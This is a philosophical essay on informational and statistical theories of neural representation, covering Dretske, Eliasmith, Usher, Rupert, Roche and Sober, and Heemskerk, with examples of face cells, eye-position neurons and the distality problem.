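Hussain reports that the real bacteria also respond to oxygen, and swim back towards higher concentrations when there is too little of it. So "oxygen-free water" is probably not quite what they are looking for. Oxygen also gives them a second source of information about their surroundings, but it is not clear that magnetism and oxygen act on a single internal state, as Dretske's next proposal requires.

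### Several routes and new ones

On that proposal, the organism has at least two ways of detecting the same thing. A kangaroo rat, for example, might detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, with either being enough to produce the same internal state. Since either stimulus can produce the state, it isn't about one of them in particular, and the snake seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary. Garson argues that perceptual constancy is a special case of this arrangement, in which all the stimuli belong to one sense. He therefore prefers Dretske's more general account to Schulte's, which is limited to sensory-perceptual states.

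Two routes are not enough to single out the snake, though. If we replace the two retinal patterns in the earlier example with a sight and a sound that never occur together, the numbers stay the same, so the state still shares as much information with "this sight or that sound" as with the snake.

Dretske's answer is that some animals can learn new ways to detect the same thing. If the rat learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the list of stimuli that produce its state grows from two to three, and may grow again later. At any one time, one can still describe the triggers as a finite disjunction. But Dretske argues that if the state has a function that stays the same as the animal learns, no such disjunction can describe that function. The stimuli on the list change, but they are all signs of a snake.

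Ryder sees no reason to assume that the function stays the same, because learning often changes the content of a concept. Someone who once confused mass with weight, for example, can learn to distinguish them. The state only has to keep serving the same need, and an animal can meet one need in different ways. The rat may need to avoid snakes throughout its life, but its state may not always have the function of indicating the same thing.

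He also argues that if learning only adds triggers, one disjunction does stay the same, namely the longest, which includes every stimulus the animal will ever learn to use. The set of possible triggers may be very large, but he doubts that it is infinite.

Learning also removes triggers, so one might reply that even the longest list fails to describe the state throughout. But animals also drop triggers when they correct mistakes. Suppose the rat used to react to dry grass rustling in the wind and has stopped. We would naturally say that the rustling made it represent a snake that wasn't there, and that it has corrected this mistake. This assumes that the state was already about snakes. Without that assumption, the state might have been about snakes or rustling grass before the change, and about snakes alone after it.

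In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, Slater also concludes that appealing to learning and to meaning that stays constant over time fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Feser worries instead that an account based on biological needs has trouble with meanings that serve no such need.

Garson defends a modified version of Dretske's solution. Dretske allowed that the state has one constant content, the snake, and one that changes as the animal learns, the current list of stimuli. But Garson thinks the list is never the content, even at a single moment. On teleosemantic theories, content depends on function, and no mechanism found throughout the species has the function of producing the state in response to that particular list. Different rats learn different signs, but they share a mechanism for producing the state in response to whatever signs each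 rat has learned.

This is a good answer to the claim that the state is about some fixed list of stimuli, including Ryder's longest list, but it may not show that the state is about the snake. "Whatever stimuli learning recruits" leaves the list open but still describes events at the rat's eyes, ears and nose. To prefer the snake, we need to add that learning recruits those stimuli because they go with snakes, and that the mechanism evolved for avoiding snakes. Much of the case for the snake then rests on the history of selection, though Dretske wanted it to rest on the number of routes.

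The solution also works only for animals that can learn new signs, as Garson accepts. An animal born with a fixed set of triggers may share the same list with every member of its species, and in that case Garson's reason for rejecting the list no longer applies.

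## Face cells in visual cortex and the strongest correlate

The fusiform face area is a patch on the underside of the human brain that becomes more active when a person sees a face than when they see a house or some other object. It responds to faces seen from the front and from the side, and neuroscientists usually say that it represents faces. Dretske's original definition of information can't support this claim because it requires certainty, and the probabilities that neuroscientists measure never reach 1, as Eliasmith (2005) points out in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*. According to the theories in this section, which require neither certainty nor function, a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly.

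Brain scans measure whole patches of tissue, but in monkeys researchers have also recorded single cells that fire strongly in response to faces. For simplicity, suppose that a group of such cells either fires or doesn't. The target is the presence of a face in view, not the person's report of it.

### Three versions of the theory

Chris Eliasmith proposed the "statistical dependence hypothesis" in his 2000 dissertation. As Artiga and Sebastián quote it, the content of a neural response depends on "the causally related set that has the highest statistical dependence with the neural states". Statistical dependence largely determines the content, and the causal requirement is mainly there to exclude cases such as two mental states that are correlated only because they share a cause.

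One can measure this dependence in two directions. An experimenter who records from a cell while showing a monkey faces, bars and spirals learns P(r | s), the probability of a response r given a stimulus s. Eliasmith calls this the observer's perspective, because the experimenter already knows what is on the screen. The monkey's brain has only the response and must infer the probable stimulus, so the relevant quantity from the animal's perspective is P(s | r). Eliasmith thinks neuroscientists and philosophers have neglected the animal's perspective, and his hypothesis uses both perspectives. Eliasmith (2005) adds that content also depends on how later neurons decode the response.

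The psychologist Marius Usher made a similar idea more exact in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). In Artiga and Sebastián's statement of his theory, an internal state R represents S if and only if

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other candidate content S′, and

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other internal state R′.

The first inequality compares different contents for one state. If the face cells fire for 80% of faces, 10% of clocks and 2% of houses, they satisfy it for faces. The second inequality compares different states for one content. Artiga and Sebastián imagine a group of cells that responds to all mammals, and to dogs most of all. This group satisfies the first inequality for dogs. But if another group responds only to dogs, a dog is more probable when that group fires than when the mammal cells do, so the mammal cells do not represent dogs.

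Both inequalities come from the information that one event carries about another, log₂ [P(R | S) / P(R)], which is positive when S makes R more likely. P(R) is the same for every content S, so ranking contents by this quantity is the same as ranking them by P(R | S). By Bayes' theorem, the ratio also equals P(S | R) / P(S). P(S) is the same for every state R, so ranking states by this quantity is the same as ranking them by P(S | R). Usher calls the quantity mutual information, but it applies to a single pair of events, whereas the mutual information in the earlier sections is an average over all pairs.

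Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, explains why we should compare candidate contents by how reliably each sets off the state, rather than by how often each is present when the state occurs. A vulnerable animal may raise so many false alarms that its "danger" state usually occurs when there is no danger. If danger still sets off the state more reliably than anything else does, the state represents danger. Usher regards such errors as a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain, not as malfunctions, so he sees no need for biological functions to explain them.

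Robert Rupert's 1999 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as the Best Test Theory, uses only the first inequality. It also limits possible contents to natural kinds, roughly the kinds of thing the sciences study. On this theory, a state represents the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it.

### Why the strongest dependence is too near

Artiga and Sebastián begin with a case that seems ideal for these theories. Suppose some cells in the face area fire strongly and selectively when a face is present, and a face is the thing most likely to be present when they fire. The cells then seem to represent faces. But faces affect them only through earlier neural activity, for instance in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. As with the dog and the early visual areas, the cells will normally depend even more strongly on that activity, so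 the theories imply that the cells represent it.

Excluding brain states from the candidates would not be enough, because the cells may depend at least as strongly on "face-looking things", such as masks and good photographs, as on faces, and even more strongly on the features by which people recognise face-looking things. Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem, because the theories select a definite content, but one at the wrong distance.

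Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, object that Artiga and Sebastián only assert that the dependence is stronger for nearer causes. The thalamus is a poor example of this. Artiga and Sebastián describe thalamic cells that are active whenever there is a face, but cells that relay signals from the eyes are also active when there is a house. The face cells usually don't fire when there is a house, so they are less likely to fire given general activity in the thalamus than given a face.

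The objection must specify which activity drives the face cells. Faces in different places and different light produce different patterns in the thalamus, so the candidate must be either one pattern among very many or a long disjunction of them. Constancy gave us a reason to reject single patterns when the measure was average mutual information, but not under Usher's first inequality, which ignores how often a pattern occurs. By that measure, a rare pattern that almost always sets off the face cells is a stronger correlate than "face", because some faces are in deep shadow or half hidden and don't set them off.

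We can apply both of Usher's inequalities to the earlier chain of noisy stages. Suppose the chain starts with a face instead of an animal, the face is in view half the time, and the next two stages are early visual activity and the face cells, with each link wrong 10% of the time. The face cells fire on 90% of the occasions when the early activity occurs, but on only 82% of the occasions when there is a face. By the first inequality, then, they don't represent the face. The second inequality also rules them out in favor of the early activity, because a face is 90% likely given the early activity and only 82% likely given that the face cells fire. Together, the inequalities imply that the early activity represents the face and the face cells represent the early activity. In a longer chain of this kind, every state would represent the one just before it.

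Neuroscientists don't talk this way, although Usher and Eliasmith both present their theories as close to neuroscientific practice. An experimenter compares faces with houses, bars and spirals, because those are things she can put on a screen. She doesn't include earlier neural activity in the comparison, so it can't turn out to be the strongest correlate. Usher makes a similar restriction when he says that a cell's firing indicates one kind of thing rather than any other kind "known by the network". If the possible contents include only categories of things in the world, faces have a good chance of being the strongest correlate. But the content is then distant because of the restriction, not because of the strength of the dependence.

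### Natural kinds, mimics and functions

Rupert's theory restricts contents to natural kinds, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that this doesn't solve the problem. If photons or types of neural state are natural kinds, they remain possible contents and the original problem returns. If they aren't, the theory implies that nobody can think about them, but neuroscientists think about neural states all the time. Rupert defines natural kinds broadly, to include any kind that is interesting and useful to a successful science, as long as that science doesn't deal in mental content. Types of neural activity surely qualify. It is less clear that faces do, so the restriction could even exclude the content we want.

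Even among things at the right distance, a state can depend most strongly on the wrong one. The dronefly is a harmless insect that resembles a honeybee, and predators avoid both. If each insect sets off a predator's "bee" state 60% of the time, the two sides of Usher's first inequality are equal, so the state doesn't represent bees. If bees then evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, the state would represent droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the predator's behaviour would then make no sense, because droneflies are good food. Rupert seems willing to accept such conclusions. He discusses a female animal whose mate-choosing state correlates best with males of another species, and suggests that the state may represent those males.

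Artiga and Sebastián also complain that, on these theories, killing some bees could change what a predator's state represents. This seems unfair to the comparison between bees and droneflies, which concerns how often a bee sets off the state when one is present. Killing other bees doesn't change that. But the main objection stands, because the resemblance that makes the dronefly a successful mimic also makes it as good a correlate as the bee.

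Artiga and Sebastián suggest that appealing to function might help, because face cells could have the function of representing faces even if they depend most strongly on earlier neural activity. But if states usually depend most strongly on near causes and usually represent distant things, Artiga and Sebastián point out, it is no longer obvious that information plays an important part in an informational theory.

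This seems right about how strong the dependence is, but not about whether there must be any. On Shea's account, for example, a state must at least change the probability of what it represents, and it is hard to see how cells whose firing was unrelated to faces could acquire the function of detecting them. Information could therefore help determine which contents are possible, even if function determines which of them a state has.

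Usher would rather avoid functions altogether, partly because of experiments on retraining. As he describes them, some cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex responded to cats while the monkey's task was to tell cats from dogs. When the task changed, they began to respond to another feature, such as long legs. He argues that, on a theory based on the cells' history, they should probably still count as representing cats. One could answer that the new training gave them a new function, but Usher replies that this lets current performance decide the content. His reply seems too quick, because training can matter for what it corrected as well as for the responses it produced. In any case, cats and long legs are both in the outside world, so the example doesn't help decide whether the cells represent something there or earlier neural activity.

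### Roche and Sober's test

Roche and Sober ask whether some other probabilistic rule could do better. They consider "purely probabilistic causal" theories, which choose a state's content using only a list of its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with it. Such a theory has to solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem, a task they call "the hard problem".

In the disjunction problem, the candidates are "dog", "fox" and "dog or fox". A dog and a fox are never present together, and sometimes neither is present. The state sometimes occurs when a dog is present and sometimes when a fox is. A theory can handle the problem if it selects "dog" and rejects the other two on at least one set of probabilities that meets these conditions.

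For the distality problem, the candidates are three successive causes of the state. For the face cells, they might be a friend's arrival, her face coming into view and the resulting early visual activity. Each cause raises the probability of everything after it. Each also "screens off" the causes before it. For example, once we know whether the early activity has occurred, learning whether there is a face doesn't change the probability that the face cells fire. A theory can handle this problem if it selects the face alone for at least one set of probabilities.

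Passing these tests proves little, since one contrived example is enough and the probabilities need not be realistic. Failing is much more serious, because it means that no set of probabilities would give the right answer. Roche and Sober test these rules for when a state R represents X:

| R represents X if and only if | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain given R | Fails | Fails |
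| R is certain given X | Passes | Fails |
| R raises the probability of X | Passes | Fails |
| Given R, X is more probable than any rival | Fails | Passes |
| R is more probable given X than given any rival | Passes | Fails |
| R raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Passes | Fails |
| X raises the probability of R more than any rival does | Passes | Fails |

They count eight theories because their list also includes "X raises the probability of R", which they note is equivalent to "R raises the probability of X". They miss another equivalence. They measure how much X raises the probability of R by P(R | X) − P(R). Since P(R) is the same for every rival, the rule in the bottom row always agrees with the rule that R is more probable given X than given any rival. So there are only six distinct rules, though this doesn't change the result.

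We can see why no rule passes both tests by looking at two of them. Rupert and Usher both rank candidates by P(R | X), the probability of the state given the candidate. The probability of the state given "dog or fox" is an average of its probabilities given a dog and given a fox, so if dogs set off the state more reliably, "dog" beats the disjunction. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the state always occurs with one cause and occurs 15% of the time with the other, which makes 33% for the disjunction. But the probability of the state given a face is an average too. Writing E for the early activity,

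P(R | face) = P(E | face) × P(R | E) + P(no E | face) × P(R | no E).

In the chain of noisy stages, this average is the 82% already given, compared with 90% for the early activity. The face cells are more likely to fire with the early activity than without it, so the average is lower than P(R | E) unless a face always produces the early activity. Averaging favors "dog" over the disjunction, but it favors a nearer cause over the face.

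If we instead rank candidates by P(X | R), the probability of the cause given the state, a more distant cause can rank first. In Roche and Sober's example, this probability is 63% for the near cause, 68% for the middle one and 64% for the most distant one. The middle cause ranks above the near one because it occurs whenever the near one does, and often when the near one doesn't. Unfortunately, the rule also ranks "dog or fox" above "dog", because the disjunction covers more occasions.

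Roche and Sober also combine their rules. They take all 120 selections of two or more of the seven rules and join the rules in each with "and" or with "or". None of the resulting 240 hybrids solves the hard problem. When rules are joined with "and", the right content has to pass all of them, and it loses to the disjunction on one rule or to the near cause on another. Joining them with "or" makes it easier for the right content to qualify, but the disjunction or the near cause then qualifies as well. Usher's full theory fails for a similar reason, since the face already fails his first inequality and adding a second condition can't make it qualify.

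The proof is stronger than Artiga and Sebastián's argument, but it depends on screening off. If the face cells also receive input from memory or a second route, screening off can fail for any single early state. The near rival is then usually all the inputs taken together, as in the earlier example with three stored readings.

Roche and Sober consider three ways of rescuing the probabilistic approach:

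- Weaken the rules. If a rule gives only a sufficient condition for representing something, it can't exclude any candidate. If it gives only a necessary condition, the pattern of passes and failures is the same as in the table.
- Use another measure of association. The correlation coefficient that statisticians use always favours the near cause when the screening-off condition holds. Average mutual information never favours the distant cause over the near one, which follows from the data processing inequality.
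- Change how the rules measure an increase in probability. If a rule ranks candidates by P(X | R)² − P(X)², it can pass both tests.

Roche and Sober find some promise in the last of these, but they don't defend the rule itself, and they see no particular reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them. The rule also fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test, which requires that dogs and foxes each make the state more likely, as they ordinarily do when a fox causes a mistake. The rule that compares simple increases in probability fails this version too, because the increase for "dog or fox" is the sum of the increases for each animal.

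They conclude that philosophers should keep looking, as biologists keep looking for adaptive explanations after some have failed. The result allows for this, since it covers only particular rules. But an arbitrary formula that passes an easy test and fails a more realistic one gives only a weak reason to continue.

### What neuroscientists ask for besides correlation

Neuroscientists themselves want more than a strong correlation before they say that cells represent faces. In 2026, Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, identified four kinds of evidence that researchers use. Let r be the neural response, s the feature it may represent and n some other feature. Three of the criteria have formulas:

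- Sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes. It is high if we can tell from the face cells whether a face is in view.
- Specificity is I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in r that s explains. It is high if little besides faces affects the cells.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s). It is high if, once we know whether there is a face, a feature such as the lighting tells us nothing more about the response.

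The fourth criterion, functionality, requires later processes to get their information about s from r and use it. Because this requirement is causal, intervening on r is the best way to test it.

These criteria help explain why researchers prefer late areas to early ones as vehicles for faces or objects. The data processing inequality implies that sensitivity can't increase along a causal chain, but Pohl and colleagues report that later visual areas tend to be more specific to complex features and more invariant to simple ones such as orientation. The criteria may also favour a distant content over a near one, depending on the near candidate.

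Low sensitivity counts against the detailed retinal image as what face cells represent. The image has enormous entropy, and face cells that only distinguish faces from everything else reduce that entropy very little, so their sensitivity to the image is close to zero. Specificity supports the image instead, since the full image explains at least as much of the cells' response as the presence of a face does.

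Sensitivity is also evidence against the state representing any single retinal pattern. In the earlier example with an object, two patterns and a decoy, the state's sensitivity is 0.76 for the object and 0.35 for one of the patterns. Invariance is further evidence, because when that pattern is absent, the state can still respond to the object through the other one.

The hard case is again a simple near candidate that includes whatever early activity drives the face cells. Using the chain of noisy stages again, we can compare this activity with the face:

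| Measure for the face cells | Face in view | Early activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Specificity | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Invariance to the other candidate | 0.69 | 1 |
| Sensitivity with the other candidate held fixed | 0 | 0.45 |

The early activity does better on every measure. The bottom row is a test that Pohl and colleagues recommend for removing confounds. Suppose a neural response seems to represent the ripeness of apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones don't, the response might really be to colour. The experimenter can check by holding colour fixed and seeing whether the response still varies with ripeness. If we hold the early activity fixed, the face cells carry no further information about the face. By this test, the face cells are about early neural activity rather than the face.

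Pohl and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they apply their framework only to features of the participant's environment. They also say that it describes how neuroscientists study representations and isn't meant to settle what a representation is. Considering only environmental features is sensible for a researcher who wants to know whether some cells respond to faces or to round objects. But it means the informational criteria favour faces over earlier neural activity only because the framework doesn't consider that activity.

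Functionality is more promising, although a successful intervention doesn't settle what the cells represent. If stimulating the face cells makes someone report a face, then later processes use the cells' activity. But the stimulation bypasses both the face and the early visual activity, so the result would be the same whichever of them the cells represent. What the person does with the information gives a good reason to say that the cells represent faces. She greets a friend or notices that he looks upset, and she succeeds only if his face is as she takes it to be. The state of her early visual areas matters only as a means to that. However, this reason depends on what the behaviour is for, and Usher had hoped to explain content without asking that.

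## Eye-position neurons and the rule that excludes internal causes

Face cells respond to something that happens before they fire, but neurons that control movement, which are closer to the system's output, often represent something that happens after they fire. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) uses two such cases to show a problem with his own hypothesis that a state refers to the cause it depends on most strongly. He then adds a rule to fix the problem.

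The first case is the system that keeps the eyes pointed in a chosen direction. A part of the midbrain called the superior colliculus computes how far the eyes need to move. Its signal eventually reaches a group of neurons called the neural integrator as a velocity command, such as 500 degrees per second for 20 milliseconds. The integrator adds this 10-degree movement to the eye's previous position, holds the result, and sends it to the motor neurons, which drive the eye muscles.

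Eliasmith says that the integrator represents the eye's horizontal position. The integrator's activity causes that position, but he sees no reason why a representation must come after what it represents. The eye's position is both the system's output and a condition in the world, since the eye muscles and the eyeball are outside the nervous system. Moving objects attract the gaze, so they also correlate with the integrator's activity, but more weakly, because people move their eyes for many other reasons.

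A small example shows which candidates do better than the eye's position. Suppose the eye starts in the centre and makes two jumps, each 10 degrees to the left or right with equal probability. The integrator then holds one of three positions: 20 degrees left, centre or 20 degrees right. The motor neurons and muscles always follow the integrator, but 10% of the time something in the eye socket makes the eye stop at one of the other two positions, each equally often.

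| Candidate | In the nervous system? | Information shared with the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| The last velocity command | Yes | 0.5 bits |
| Both velocity commands together | Yes | 1.5 bits |
| The motor neurons' activity | Yes | 1.5 bits |
| The contraction of the eye muscles | No | 1.5 bits |
| The eye's position | No | 0.95 bits |

Eliasmith says we can't tell from the strength of dependence and a causal link whether the integrator refers to the velocity command or to the eye's position. In this example, a single command is a weak rival to eye position, because the same command can occur at many eye positions. The full series of commands and the motor neurons are much stronger rivals, and they are internal too.

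### A prediction of feedback from the arm

Eliasmith takes his other case from work by Rick Grush. When someone reaches for a pen, the brain sends a motor command to the arm and a copy of it to an emulator, a circuit that predicts the feedback the moving arm will produce. The prediction is ready before the feedback arrives, so the brain can start slowing the arm before the fingers touch the pen.

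According to Eliasmith, the emulator's activity depends most strongly on the feedback, which is itself a neural signal. A rule that excluded the feedback because it comes after the prediction would also exclude the eye's position, which comes after the integrator's activity and is what he wants the integrator to represent. He considers it a strength of his hypothesis that it allows a state to refer to something that hasn't happened yet. Here he follows Pete Mandik, who argued that theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's can't explain such representations.

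Eliasmith concludes that his hypothesis leads to "a kind of solipsism". A neural state probably depends most strongly on another neural state that acts on it, so a person's mental states would mostly be about each other. He adds that if referents were always this close to the states that represent them, his theory couldn't explain misrepresentation.

### Three conditions on a referent

Eliasmith uses "referent" for the thing a state represents, as distinct from the properties the state attributes to it. In the 2000 version of his theory, a referent has to meet three conditions:

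1. It has the highest statistical dependence with the state.
2. Energy passes from it to the state, or from the state to it.
3. No computational description accounts for the dependence between them.

The second condition restates the theory's causal requirement in terms of energy. If two people look at the same cat, their neural states may depend more strongly on each other than on the cat, but no energy passes between their brains. The third condition, the new rule, concerns computational descriptions, which specify how neurons transform the values they receive, for example by adding up velocities to get a position. Such descriptions link the integrator to the velocity commands and the motor neurons, and the emulator to the feedback, so the rule excludes them as referents. Eliasmith concludes that the integrator refers to the eye's position and the emulator to the arm's.

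The arm's position may not meet the second condition, though. Eliasmith says that energy flows from the emulator to the feedback, but the command that moves the arm doesn't pass through the emulator. The arm and the emulator both receive it, much as two people both receive light from one cat. The emulator affects the arm only when the brain uses its prediction to adjust the movement. If the brain never did this, the second condition would exclude the arm as well as the feedback.

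The third condition doesn't exclude every internal state. Eliasmith imagines looking at a live scan of his own brain and thinking about one of the neural states it shows. He supposes that his thought depends most strongly on that state. Energy passes from the state to the thought through the scanner and the screen, and no computation inside his brain explains the dependence. The thought therefore refers to something in his own head, which seems right.

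Eliasmith (2005) makes the rule stricter in *Neurosemantics and Categories*. He now calls the solipsism "a rather artificial problem", because a theory of representation is about how a system relates to what it represents. He therefore looks for referents only outside the system, which he takes to be the whole nervous system. Taken literally, this rule excludes the neural state on the scan.

Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, object that the rule seems ad hoc, since they see no reason for it except that the theory fails without it. But Eliasmith gave a reason in 2000. He thinks theories that define a state's meaning by its role among other states can't explain how a thought comes to be true or false of the world, and his own theory would have the same fault if computational links fixed the referent. This is a good reason to want referents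 outside the computation, but it doesn't show that the strongest correlate outside will be the right one.

### Light, muscles and other near causes outside the brain

The screen in the scanner example is closer to the thought than the neural state is. If the scanner sometimes makes errors, the thought will follow the screen, so it will probably depend more strongly on the screen than on the neural state. The rule doesn't exclude the screen, because the screen is outside the brain. Eliasmith gets the answer he wants by supposing that the neural state is the strongest correlate.

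He does discuss the problem for someone watching a dog in a field. Why does her "dog" state refer to the dog and not to the photons travelling from the dog to her eyes? He first replies that the state hardly depends on any particular photons, because her retina absorbs them and her neurons go on firing. A better rival is the set of all photons that have ever bounced off the dog, each taken just before it hits the retina. Eliasmith has three arguments against this set:

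- The dog is a much simpler referent, and it is what the photons in the set have in common.
- The state also depends on how the dog sounds, smells and feels. If someone adds sound waves and molecules to the set, the dog is still the source of them all.
- People use the state to attribute properties such as being vicious, which photons can't have.

These are sensible reasons for preferring the dog, but none of them is about how strongly the state depends on it. Eliasmith also compares the dog with a weak alternative. He defines the set by the dog, so it leaves out light from a fox or a photograph that causes the same state. An alternative defined by the pattern of light, whatever the source, includes those cases and can depend on the state more strongly than the dog does. Simplicity and the way people use the state then have to outweigh that dependence for the dog to be preferred.

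Eliasmith accepts light as the referent of some states. On his theory, the cones in the retina represent the rate at which photons hit them, and a map in the superior colliculus represents average rates over large parts of the visual field. He thinks states first refer to objects in the world in the visual cortex, where some cells respond to the orientation of an edge whatever the lighting. His theory therefore needs a way to exclude light as the referent of the "dog" state without also excluding it for the cones.

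The eye muscles raise the same problem on the output side. In the example above, their contraction shares 1.5 bits with the integrator, while the eye's position shares only 0.95. The muscles are outside the nervous system, so the 2005 rule allows them as candidates, and the integrator then refers to a contraction. The rule would exclude the contraction if the muscles were part of the computation, and Eliasmith gives a reason to count them when he says that the muscles and the mechanics of the eye together decode the represented position into an actual one. But that would make the eye's movement part of the computation too, and the rule would then also exclude the eye's position. Simplicity helps less here than it did with the dog, because a muscle contraction is not obviously more complicated than an eye position.

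### Whether computation presupposes representation

To apply the rule, we need to know which states a computation connects. Sebastián and Artiga point out that many philosophers think what a computation is depends partly on what its states represent. If so, we would have to know what the integrator represents before we could use the rule to find out. Sebastián and Artiga acknowledge that this view is controversial.

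Describing the integrator as turning eye velocities into an eye position does seem to assume what its activity represents. But we can also describe the neurons as keeping a running total of their inputs, without saying what any of the numbers stand for. That description is enough to show that internal processing explains why the integrator's activity depends on the earlier commands. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) discusses the views of the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks that cognitive scientists identify internal states by the mathematical functions they compute, not by their contents. If she is right, the rule needn't be circular.

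Eliasmith's method for describing neural computation is harder to separate from content. Researchers can often decode several quantities from the same neurons, such as an object's position x and its square, x². Eliasmith says that the neurons represent the quantity on which all the others depend. Two quantities can sometimes each be a function of the other, so he also requires that the quantity belong to a useful scientific theory. Position, unlike its square, is a standard quantity in physics, so the neurons represent position. This is a reasonable way for a scientist to choose a description. Because it relies on judgements about what the neurons represent, though, the rule is safer if it uses only the bare mathematical description.

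### States about one's own mental states

A person can see something red and also notice that she is seeing it. When she notices this, she has a metarepresentation, a representation of another representation. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state such as seeing red is conscious only if a metarepresentation, probably in the prefrontal cortex, represents it.

Neural processing connects the visual state with the further state, and a computational description presumably explains the dependence between them. Eliasmith's rule therefore implies that the further state can't represent the visual state. Sebastián and Artiga object that a definition of representation shouldn't be enough to refute a higher-order theory, though they don't claim that such theories are true. The scanner example doesn't help, because people notice what they are seeing without a scanner.

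Without the rule, the theory makes the opposite mistake. A state that represents a moving red object combines colour and motion states from partly separate brain areas. The combined state probably depends most strongly on those states, so the theory would count it as a metarepresentation. Usher suggests in a footnote that contents could be restricted to objective properties of the world, which would exclude the colour and motion states. But Sebastián and Artiga reply that this would also exclude every thought about a mental state, and perhaps thoughts about colours and money.

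They also describe a case in which a state depends most strongly on something too distant to be its target. Suppose a smell that usually accompanies red fruit can also set off the state by which a person notices that she is seeing red. When her visual state misses a red fruit, the smell may set off the noticing anyway. The noticing could then depend more strongly on red fruit than on the visual state, and the theory would imply that it is about fruit. Sebastián and Artiga accept that this takes unusual circumstances, but whether someone can think about her own seeing still shouldn't depend on what red fruit smells like.

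A theorist might accept that the state of a simple animal such as a frog represents light and not a fly. Sebastián and Artiga think this response is much less plausible for metarepresentations, because seeing red and noticing that one sees red explain very different behaviour. Someone who sees a red apple may pick it, but if she notices that she is seeing red, she may wonder whether the lighting is misleading her.

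### Choosing candidates by what a subsystem does

Heemskerk also restricts the candidates, but he doesn't exclude everything inside the system. On his theory, which he calls maxMI, a state represents whichever item in a set of candidates shares the most mutual information with it. If several items tie, they all belong to the state's "content profile". He adds three constraints:

- The only differences in the state that count are those that later parts of the brain can use. If the next neuron responds to every second spike and no other neuron picks up the rest, we should count only every second spike.
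- The only differences in the item that count are those that the senses can detect.
- The function of the relevant part of the brain limits the set of candidates.

Heemskerk uses "function" in the philosopher Robert Cummins's sense, to mean the contribution a part makes to something the larger system can do. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps explain how blood circulates. Functions in this sense don't depend on history, so a being that formed by chance with a brain just like a human one would have states with the same functions.

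Suppose a part of the brain helps people to recognise faces. The candidate contents of one of its states might be the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. We then measure which of these shares the most information with the state. Heemskerk limits the candidates for a reason independent of the distality problem, which is that colours, lines and shapes can be combined into endless possible contents, and nobody could compare them all.

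The limit also affects the choice between near and distant causes. A person recognises faces, not her own early visual activity, so that activity isn't a candidate for what the state represents, even if it shares more information with the state than the faces do. Heemskerk is less worried about near contents than Shea is. He thinks they are a problem for explaining why an organism has a state, whereas neuroscientists use contents to explain how the state helps it do something.

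This restriction is still needed even if, as he also replies, perception is almost certainly not a Markov chain. Like the state that stored three readings, the integrator shares more information with the distant candidate, the eye's position, than with either velocity command alone. But it shares even more with both commands together, so the function has to exclude that combination.

It is unclear whether MaxMI allows metarepresentation. Heemskerk says that a state can represent another part of the same system, which seems to allow it. But the senses don't detect a person's own visual states, except through something like a brain scan. If we apply his second constraint literally, the theory allows Eliasmith's thought about the scan but excludes the ordinary experience of noticing that one is seeing red.

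Another problem is that a less detailed candidate never scores higher on mutual information than a more detailed version of it. A face's shape and lighting together share at least as much information with a state as its shape does alone. Heemskerk suggests redefining an item until the state leaves little about it uncertain, and says that this increases the mutual information. Leaving out details does reduce the remaining uncertainty, but it can't increase the mutual information. The simpler candidate can at best tie, when the lighting makes no difference to the state. Any preference for it has to come from the constraints or from a different measure.

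### Does the restriction assume the content?

Egan argues that scientists' interests determine which content they choose. The same cells may vary with faces, face-like shapes and two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, researchers say the cells represent faces because they want to explain face recognition, and describing the cells this way helps readers see the point of the work.

Heemskerk's account of scientific practice partly supports this. He says that researchers first assign functions to brain areas based on the general kinds of stimuli that activate them, then use those functions to search for more specific contents. In his main example, a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao, the researchers started by assuming that the area they studied helps the brain represent the identity of complex objects. If "helps to recognise faces" just meant "represents faces", anyone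 applying the restriction would be assuming what they were supposed to discover by measurement.

It doesn't assume everything, though, because knowing that an area helps people recognise faces doesn't tell us which features its cells represent. Cells that seem to respond to faces may instead respond to a combination of shape features that could also appear on other objects. Egan thinks contents belong in the explanation itself only if changing them would make a difference to the system. Heemskerk accepts this requirement and argues that the Chang and Tsao study meets it, because what the system can discriminate and decode limits the possible contents. This is a good answer to the claim that researchers can choose any facial feature they like.

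The restriction is a weaker answer to the distality problem. A face affects a cell only through early visual activity, and later parts of the brain can use the cell's response equally well whether we describe it as responding to the face or to that activity. The early activity is not among the candidates because we described the capacity as recognising faces. If we described it as classifying patterns of early activity, those patterns would be candidates, and the cell would probably count as representing them. The restriction therefore leaves open which feature the cell represents, but largely fixes in advance how far back in the causal chain that feature lies.

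We can partly test the assumption by looking at behaviour. If damage to a brain area stopped someone from telling her friends apart, while she could still describe their hair and clothes, we would have evidence that the area contributes to recognising people, without first knowing what any of its cells represent. But with the integrator, the same kind of evidence supports more than one description. If damage to it made the eye drift, we could say that it normally keeps the eye pointing in one direction or that it keeps the eye muscles contracted by the right amount. The first description makes the eye's position a candidate, while the second makes the muscle contraction one, and the contraction shares more information with the integrator than the eye's position does.

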